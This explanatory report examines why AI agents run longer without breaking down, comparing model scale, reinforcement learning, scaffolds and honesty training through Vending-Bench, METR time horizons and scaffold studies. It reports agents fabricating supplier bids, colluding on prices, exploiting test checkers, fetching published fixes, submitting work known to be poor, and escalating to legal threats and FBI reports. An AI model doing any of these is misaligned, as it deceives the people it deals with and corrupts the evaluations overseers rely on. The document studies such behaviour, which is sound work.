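# What made AI agents run longer without breaking down: larger models, reinforcement learning or scaffolds

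## The candidate causes and why they are hard to separate

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which let it work through a task in many steps. In early 2025, agents often failed on long tasks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, managing a simulated vending machine, assumed its orders had been delivered before they arrived, declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI. According to Anthropic, which develops Claude, dozens of agents running a later Claude model worked largely on their own for 11 days in August 2026 and finished a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has a rival project, compiled the 13 million lines and confirmed in a blog post, Xena's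 *FLT* (2026), that the proof checks out.

The change between those dates was broad. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Lance Martin, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, charts the time horizon of successive Claude models. The time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. It rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Four plausible causes of such a rise are larger pretrained models, reinforcement learning on long tasks, better software around the model, and training aimed at honesty. We can't tell these causes apart by comparing the vending machine and the proof, because the two runs differ in task, model, number of agents and software all at once.

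### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent only reads and writes text. An ordinary program called the scaffold, which many developers call the "harness", does the rest. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model.

In each pass through the loop, the scaffold sends the model the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request to do something such as run a command or send an email. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the model stops requesting tools or the scaffold reaches a limit its designer set.

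The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's interface, for example, doesn't store earlier turns, so the scaffold must resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions every time. The text the model reads grows with each step, up to a limit set by the model's context window. OpenAI's explanation of the loop inside its coding agent Codex defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for one call, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a window of 200,000 is full after about 200 steps, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to finish a single request.

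Resending the record also makes token counts a poor measure of how much happened in a run. Backlund and Petersson's runs used around 25 million tokens each, although in most of them the agent saw at most the last 30,000 tokens of its history at a time. Much of the total must be the same text read repeatedly. Anthropic's figure of about six billion tokens for the Fermat proof counts only output, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

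When the context window fills, the scaffold has to drop something or the run ends. *Vending-Bench* uses the crudest method, which is to drop the oldest text. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a smaller representation once it passes a set length (InfoQ, 2026). A scaffold can also remove stale material such as old tool results while the run continues (context editing), give the model a memory tool for writing notes to files and reading them later, or start again with only a handover note in the context (a context reset).

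All of these lose information or risk keeping the wrong information. Martin points out that whatever a summary omits may be unavailable later, and that an incorrect note in memory can make the agent repeat the same mistake. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, lists symptoms familiar to programmers: the model forgets, declares a task complete when it is not, and brings back a bug it fixed nine turns earlier. Performance can also decline well before the context limit as tokens accumulate, which Isabella He (2026) calls "context rot" in *Context engineering*.

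In an early study, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's context window filled and when it stopped making sales. At least some of the breakdowns therefore had a cause other than running out of memory, so better memory may not fully explain why agents now run longer.

### What each cause could contribute

Pretraining is the first stage in making a model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. The model's size, its training data and the computing power used at this stage set its base capability. The simplest way for pretraining to lengthen a run is to lower the error rate per step. If a single mistake ruins a run and mistakes occur at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the average number of steps before the first mistake. In the vending simulation, a more capable model might have read the delivery notice correctly and avoided the escalation.

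Post-training covers all training after pretraining. The most relevant part here is agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts multi-step tasks with tools. Over many complete attempts, called rollouts, training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. This could teach persistence and recovery, since an agent that checks the stock again the next morning will finish more tasks than one that gives up. The mechanism differs from that of pretraining because the agent may make as many mistakes as before but recover from them.

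The scaffold could lengthen a run by giving agents the facts they need. In the Fermat project, the agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each mathematical statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent that remembered nothing from the previous week could look up which statements still needed a proof. Scaffolds also matter because runs can exhaust a machine's resources. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) put about 100 agents on one shared machine and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processor capacity ran out. Such failures are not evidence about the model's coherence, but fixing them can look like a gain in endurance.

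Honesty training is also a form of post-training, but it works differently. The model has only the record that the scaffold resends to go on. If that record includes a fabricated action, such as a test the model never ran, every later step builds on a result that does not exist. A model less prone to fabricating actions would keep its record usable for longer.

Outside checks can do part of the job of honesty training. Lean rejects an invalid proof whatever an agent says about it, so the Fermat run is weak evidence for or against honesty training. An agent can also run steadily while being dishonest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record mean balance of $11,182 over a simulated year of competitive vending while fabricating supplier bids. Lying to a supplier can raise the score, but a false entry in the agent's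 own record would more likely lower it. Of these two kinds of dishonesty, only false entries give a reason to expect honesty training to lengthen runs.

A single piece of good behaviour can fit several of these explanations. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the third day of the Fermat run, one agent dropped its planned route after another agent pointed out that a claim behind it was wrong. The first agent needed enough mathematical knowledge to follow the objection, which suggests pretraining. Reinforcement learning might have taught it to give up a plan it had already adopted. The objection reached it because the project had many agents working together and reviewing one another's statements. The transcript doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the recovery.

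### Why a new release settles nothing alone

Anthropic says the first attempts at the Fermat project failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after switching to the Prove2Me platform. DAPLab (2026), writing from the Columbia University side of the project, credits the platform because agents without a shared graph lost state and duplicated work. That reading is reasonable, but it comes from the platform's makers, and Anthropic did not include the model version, team size or token budget for the failed attempts in its announcement.

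In November, Martin and colleagues reported that agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced the proof without Prove2Me, in 28.7 hours and with a third of the output tokens. The stronger model may have made the special scaffold unnecessary, and it may well deserve most of the credit, but the experiment cannot show this because other conditions also changed. The team had grown from dozens of agents to 1,000, each on its own virtual machine, with a shared database for claiming tasks and exchanging notes. The agents also began with 47 lemmas already proved in the first project and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. Martin and colleagues call it a toy experiment and did not design it to separate the effects of these changes.

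The causes are usually harder to separate in commercial releases than in this case. A new model may come with more pretraining, new reinforcement learning tasks, revised honesty training and an updated scaffold, and laboratories rarely publish which change had which effect. Anthropic describes the model behind the first Fermat proof only as a general-purpose research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". Even people close to the work can be unsure. Martin did not know why frontier models lead on long tasks when an audience member asked him. He suggested that one possible reason for the gap between products was the large laboratories' investment in memory, security and infrastructure, which would mean that scaffolds partly explain the gap.

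### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one factor and holding the others fixed. To measure the effect of a scaffold, they run the same model on the same tasks under two scaffolds. To compare models, they keep the scaffold and swap the model. To measure the effect of a training stage, they need to test the same pretrained model with and without that stage.

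The measure of performance also has to stay the same across comparisons, and hours of running time are not a suitable measure. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor ran for a week without human intervention and produced a web browser that, in the chief executive's words, "kind of works". If another team's agents built a better browser in a day, they would rank lower by running time.

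It is hard to vary one cause while holding everything else fixed. The November repeat of the Fermat proof shows that the number of agents, the tools, the starting material and the division of labour can all change along with the model. The token budget also has to be held fixed, because a scaffold that lets an agent try three times as often may do better for that reason alone. Chance also makes long runs hard to compare, since one early misreading can decide the outcome. Backlund and Petersson ran every configuration five times and saw very large differences between runs of the same model.

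Even a fixed scaffold may suit one model better than another. Backlund and Petersson kept theirs to a basic loop with a few additions, partly because more complex designs might favour certain models. But results from a bare scaffold may understate what a model could do with better support.

The available evidence depends partly on who can run each comparison. Anyone with access to a model can change its scaffold. Outsiders can also swap one finished model for another, but finished models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so this comparison cannot show which of the two caused a difference in performance. Separating them requires access to versions of the model from intermediate stages of training, which usually only the developer has unless it releases them.

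### When two factors interact

Even a careful comparison that varies only one factor may give a result that depends on the other factors. Anthropic's engineers had an agent for long tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added context resets. With Claude Opus 4.5 the behaviour was gone, and the resets had become "dead weight". How much resets help therefore depends on the model.

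A two-by-two comparison separates the effects of two changes by testing all four combinations of them. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its long tasks, and its developer tries a new training method and a new scaffold, first separately and then together.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old training | 40% | 45% |
| New training | 45% | 60% |

The new scaffold and the new training each add 5 points alone, but together they add 20. The extra 10 points (20 − 5 − 5) are the interaction between the two changes. Perhaps the new scaffold supplies notes that only the newly trained model uses well.

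Training's contribution to the 20-point gain depends on whether it comes before or after the scaffold. If the developer installs the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 5 points and training adds 15. If training comes first, it adds 5 points and the scaffold adds 15. Removing either one from the finished system lowers the result by 15 points, so treating those losses as shares would assign 30 points of credit for a 20-point gain. Averaging over the two orders gives each 10 points, and there are respectable arguments for doing so, but this is a rule for dividing credit and doesn't measure a separate contribution from each. The table shows the combined gain and how much training adds under the old scaffold and under the new one.

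The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a long task has two separate hurdles and each change helps with one of them, the gains multiply. Each change raises success by a factor of 1.125 (45/40), so the two together should give about 50.6%. That is more than the 50% predicted by adding the gains, even though neither change affects how well the other works. The observed 60% in this example is well above both figures, so the choice of scale does not account for the interaction, though it might account for a smaller one.

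Two changes can instead make each other unnecessary. If both together had also reached only 45%, removing either one from the upgraded system would have made no difference, and neither would have appeared to matter.

Some agent studies test every combination of the factors they vary. *MerchantBench*, a simulation of an online shop, ran eight models under two agent frameworks, for 48 runs of 365 simulated days each. This design can show whether the same framework is better for every model, but it compares only finished models, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning or honesty training. Testing every combination of the four candidate causes, with just two settings for each, would take 16 combinations. At five runs per combination, that is 80 long runs, and most combinations would need a specially trained model. For a task on the scale of the Fermat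 proof, with billions of output tokens per run, this would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers instead have partial comparisons, most of which vary one or two of the causes and leave the others as the developer set them.

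## Measuring how long and how steadily an agent runs

An agent can run "longer" in at least three senses. It can work for more hours by the clock, get through more tokens or steps before it goes wrong, or finish a task that would take a person longer. These measures can give very different results. The November repeat of the Fermat proof took about a ninth as long as the first run, yet it reached the same theorem (with a head start), and few people would call it the weaker performance.

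Elapsed time is the least useful of the three, because it depends on the speed of the hardware and on how many agents share the work. It can also fall as agents improve. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code in one go.

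Token counts can also mislead, because they may include text that the scaffold resends at each step. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter review based on early access, reported that OpenAI's model stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. If that count includes resent text, a billion tokens could be 10,000 steps at 100,000 tokens each. A run can also rank among the longest by step count even though the agent stopped doing anything partway through. In one *Vending-Bench* run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them in the required format, and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

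### A business made of easy steps

Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* so that each step is easy and the difficulty comes from the length of the run. A failure is then more likely to come from losing track of the task than from lacking a skill. The agent runs a simulated vending machine with 12 slots, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders by email. To stock the machine, set prices or collect cash, it instructs a sub-agent that stands in for a worker at the machine. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula sets each day's sales from prices, product variety, weather and the calendar. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. The run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay its fee for ten days in a row.

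Because the agent normally sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, the scaffold also gives it three places to keep notes: a scratchpad, a store of labeled facts, and a database it can search by meaning. A model may still use these tools poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day but never read one back.

The score is net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. The one person who tried the task scored $844. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run but failed within days in the other four. The average is therefore a poor measure of steadiness. The worst run is a better one, although the lowest of five results is still noisy.

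Most breakdowns began when an agent tried to stock its machine before the goods had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its sub-agent to stock the machine that morning. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents got sidetracked. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, concluded that the supplier had cheated it, and sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful, then noticed the date on a delivery email and went back to selling.

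### Why memory alone does not explain the breakdowns

Memory could cause failures like these if a longer input makes the model read less accurately, or if the scaffold drops a fact the agent still needs.

Neither long input nor dropped facts alone seems to explain the failures. If long input were the only cause, performance should worsen only until the input reaches the 30,000-token cap, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its window on day 51 on average and kept selling until day 102. Dropped facts can't explain failures before the window fills, because everything is still in the agent's input. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 but filled its window on day 32, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25 but filled its window on day 111. The typical first mistake fits neither explanation well, since it concerned a recent email.

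Backlund and Petersson also varied the amount of history directly, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of it. The agents with more history did worse, and they used their note-taking tools about as much as the others. This comparison holds the model fixed but covers only one small model, with five runs per setting.

A third piece of evidence in the paper is the low correlation, only 0.167 across nine models, between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight in the published table is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns. A model that takes more steps per simulated day will fill its window in fewer days, and if it tends to fail after a certain number of steps, it will also fail in fewer days.

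Memory may still have contributed. By the time Sonnet stopped selling, its scaffold had been discarding old text for about 50 simulated days, and the paper lists forgotten orders among the failures.

### The harder version and its scores

Andon Labs, the company where Backlund and Petersson built the benchmark, followed it with *Vending-Bench 2*. The starting money and daily fee are the same, and agents are scored only on their final bank balance. A third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, with a context window of 69,000 tokens that the scaffold trims automatically. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries can run late, and customers can ask for refunds.

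In Vending-Bench 2, every run covers a full simulated year, and the headline score is the average of five runs, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The first version limited the number of messages, so an agent could get through more days by doing less each day. The fixed year removes that effect. o3-mini lasted longest in the first version, at 222 days, partly because it spent stretches of the run waiting for the next morning.

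Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 while competing against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The three could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Because an agent's income in this setup depends on what its rivals do, the balance isn't comparable with the scores of agents running alone.

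Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. That is far more than $11,182, but the gap may have little to do with endurance. Once an agent can keep a business going for the whole year, its balance depends more and more on how well it bargains and sets prices, so a newer model could double the score without being any steadier.

### How METR computes a time horizon

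METR measures the difficulty of the task instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

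In symbols, if *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the fitted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1. On 30-minute tasks, t/h is 0.25 and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. It is 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. This agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap for real models can be somewhat wider: tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post relaying METR's results, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

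METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern doesn't fit a steady risk of failure with every hour of work, though the smooth curve might suggest one. Consistent failure on a task may mean that the model lacks a skill the task needs, in which case steadier behaviour would not help.

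METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. A year of running a vending machine is harder to classify. Most days are simple, but Monday's order affects what the machine can sell on Thursday, so a different worker could take over each day only if the records were passed on.

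### The latest figures, and where the tasks ran out

Besides the figures that tdo relays, there is METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Faisal's news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives a rounder figure for GPT-6 Astra and credits it to The Information.

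| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | tdo |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

METR has enlarged its task suite and corrected a statistical mistake since the earliest of these measurements, so small differences between rows mean little. The later rows are also much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the human times for those are more often guesses than measurements. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.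 When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a suite of longer tasks, which it presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the updated chart, but also that most of the human times are now estimates, which makes the new suite's scale less certain than the old one's.

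*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparing two models on the same tasks is therefore safer than claiming that either one "can do 12-hour tasks".

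*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the paper finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about seven and a half doublings. Nearly three of them lie below 30 minutes, where a small improvement in the model could lengthen the horizon a lot.

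Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the estimates from a general capability index instead of running the models on METR's tasks. But the shorter horizons on company tasks agree with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the work as a whole.

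### What these measures can show about causes

A time horizon measures a model and its scaffold together. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable one for each model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it means the rising line on the chart combines the effects of all four candidate causes.

Targeted training could also lengthen the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, many of them hacking competitions and machine-learning problems. OpenAI has openly targeted those skills in its Codex models. Solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen the horizon, and training on similar problems might be enough to achieve that. Such a gain would come from post-training but would not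 show that the model had become better at working steadily through a long task.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. The speed-up appeared in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This pattern also fits reinforcement learning as a cause, though developers were changing other things in the same period.

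A test that is both long and hard comes closer to measuring how long and how steadily an agent runs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks in software engineering and related fields. An attempt uses 27.2 million tokens on average, about the same as a *Vending-Bench* run, and the longest used 877 million. When the test was released in June, the best coding agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of rollouts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the checking program instead of doing the work, so a poorly designed checker would have recorded some false successes. Each task has a definite result, so better bargaining can't inflate the score as it can in the vending simulation. However, a failure could still come from either a lack of skill or losing track of the task.

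Such a test is more useful when part of the system is held fixed. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that further post-training of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved its results across five long-task benchmarks and raised its score above Gemini 3.1 Pro's on *SWE-Marathon*. Both versions of Qwen3.5-9B share the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the improvement over the starting model.

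Final scores alone still don't explain why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes this criticism of tests that simulate a business, which include *MerchantBench*, and notes that some newer evaluations trace gains and losses to particular actions. The 48 year-long runs of *MerchantBench* average three for each pairing of model and framework, few enough for one bad decision to change a ranking. In *Vending-Bench*, the message logs exposed the misread delivery dates, while the balances showed only that some runs had lost money.

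## Comparing scaffolds with the model held fixed

Better scaffolds could account for part of the growth in time horizons. Researchers measure how much difference the scaffold makes by running the same model in two different scaffolds.

A comparison of scaffolds has to keep everything else the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, fixes the tasks, the exact model version, the serving software, the context window, the deadline and the random seeds. Each scaffold keeps its own prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping, since those are what the comparison tests. The token budget should match too, though even an equal budget can be unfair if it is so small that only the scaffold that uses fewer tokens can finish.

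One run per scaffold is not enough to compare scaffolds reliably. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three scaffolds on 445 coding tasks. In the first round, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one scaffold scored 3.4 points lower than another, a statistically significant difference. When both rounds were combined, no difference was significant, so anyone who had seen only the second round would have reported a scaffold effect that the combined results don't support.

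Technical faults can affect scores more than any real difference between scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Such faults are easy to miss. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini. Other faults inflate scores. When Liu and Han's agents had web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access.

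### An early comparison with the laboratory's own training

METR (2024) compared the effect of its own scaffold work with that of OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, using 195 moderately easy tasks with a limit of 500,000 tokens each. In a basic scaffold that could only run Bash and Python, the raw pretrained model succeeded about 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded about 30% of the time in the same scaffold, a gain METR reports as 26 percentage points.

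METR's engineers then improved the scaffold while keeping that version of the model. They added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, a gain of 8 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Two ready-made scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic one.

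The contrast between 26 points and 8 probably overstates the effect of training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap. Much of OpenAI's gain may also have come from teaching GPT-4 to follow instructions and use tools, which is different from teaching it to stay on course during a long task. On the other hand, the reward model is a trained component, so not all of the 8 points came from the scaffold.

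### Scores as lower bounds

A model might do better in a scaffold nobody has tried, so METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), calls its results "a reasonable lower bound" on what the models can do. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance from each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most, so the bound may be tighter for some models than for others.

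The argument holds only if scores don't overstate the model's real ability, as they can when an agent cheats or a grader accepts wrong answers. It also doesn't show how far the bound lies below what a better scaffold would achieve. If that gap is large and has been shrinking, better scaffolds could account for some of the apparent progress.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

In February 2026 METR directly compared its general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard to refine. Some readers had suspected that using the general-purpose scaffolds made METR's bound much too low.

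METR's simplest scaffold is ReAct, in which the agent takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent advises on strategy before each action, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the action with the highest rating. OpenAI's Codex is a plain loop like ReAct with a better file-editing tool. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a plain main loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan. Both products' prompts are far more elaborate than those in METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

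METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex to compare. Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The researcher then read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse, and rescored failures where the scoring code had rejected correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks. A language model also searched every run for cheating, and whatever it flagged was reviewed manually.

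METR used bootstrap samples to judge whether the remaining differences were more than luck. A bootstrap sample is a dataset made by drawing items at random from the real one and putting each item back before the next draw, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons on many such samples and counts how often each scaffold leads. If one leads in nearly all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky tasks.

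Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold had a reliable lead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which somewhat favoured Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages measure how reliably one scaffold leads, not the size of the difference. A result near 50% could also occur because the test had too few tasks to detect a real difference.

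Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon for Opus 4.5. METR ran the longer test because Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, and it might have needed more tokens than ReAct.

The researcher names other limits. OpenAI's version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might do much better there, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the time horizon. METR's versions of the two products were "still rough around the edges", and a prompt against giving up early might have helped moderately. The products are also meant for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted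 it anyway.

In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each product with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. This made the test demanding, which partly explains why the products showed no advantage.

### Where the scaffold nearly doubled the score

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by Kapoor and colleagues, compares different models using the same scaffolds. In one of its tests, CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce particular results from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The leaderboard's standard scaffold for the test was CORE-Agent.

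In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his claim and agreed in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

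Whether Opus 4.5 did better at this work than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, depended on the scaffold. It scored lower in CORE-Agent but far higher in Claude Code.

The team also found faults in the grading. They accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and dropped a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. These changes raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The 42% score used the original grading, so the scaffold's effect is the 36 points between 42% and 78%, and the other 17 points come from correcting the test.

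### Similar scores at different costs

Most recent comparisons on coding tasks are closer to METR's result. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds. The 50 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and training small models, had a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
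|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

That factor may be unreliable. Goose's figures come to roughly 500 to 750 tokens per turn, but even the deliberately minimal scaffold that Liu and Han tested sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, before any history. Goose may therefore not be counting text that it sends again each turn. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is sound because it is based on totals, but they also list differences in how tokens are counted among its likely causes. The counts for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which include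 the prompt, differ by less than a factor of two.

The scaffolds differed more in how their agents failed than in their scores. Over the two models, agents in OpenHands-SDK accepted a wrong solution as finished 14 times, while agents in Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose's agents mostly got stuck and stopped. OpenCode's agents often did too, but they ran out of time more than the others. The patterns were similar for both models, which suggests that the scaffold caused them. However, some of the differences come from the set-up. OpenCode had no limit on turns, so its agents couldn't fail by reaching one.

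Liu and Han ran the same scaffold more than once to see how much the results changed, a control that most such studies lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed the outcome of 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

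These results extend METR's finding to a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three Claude Code runs, against 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. But GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

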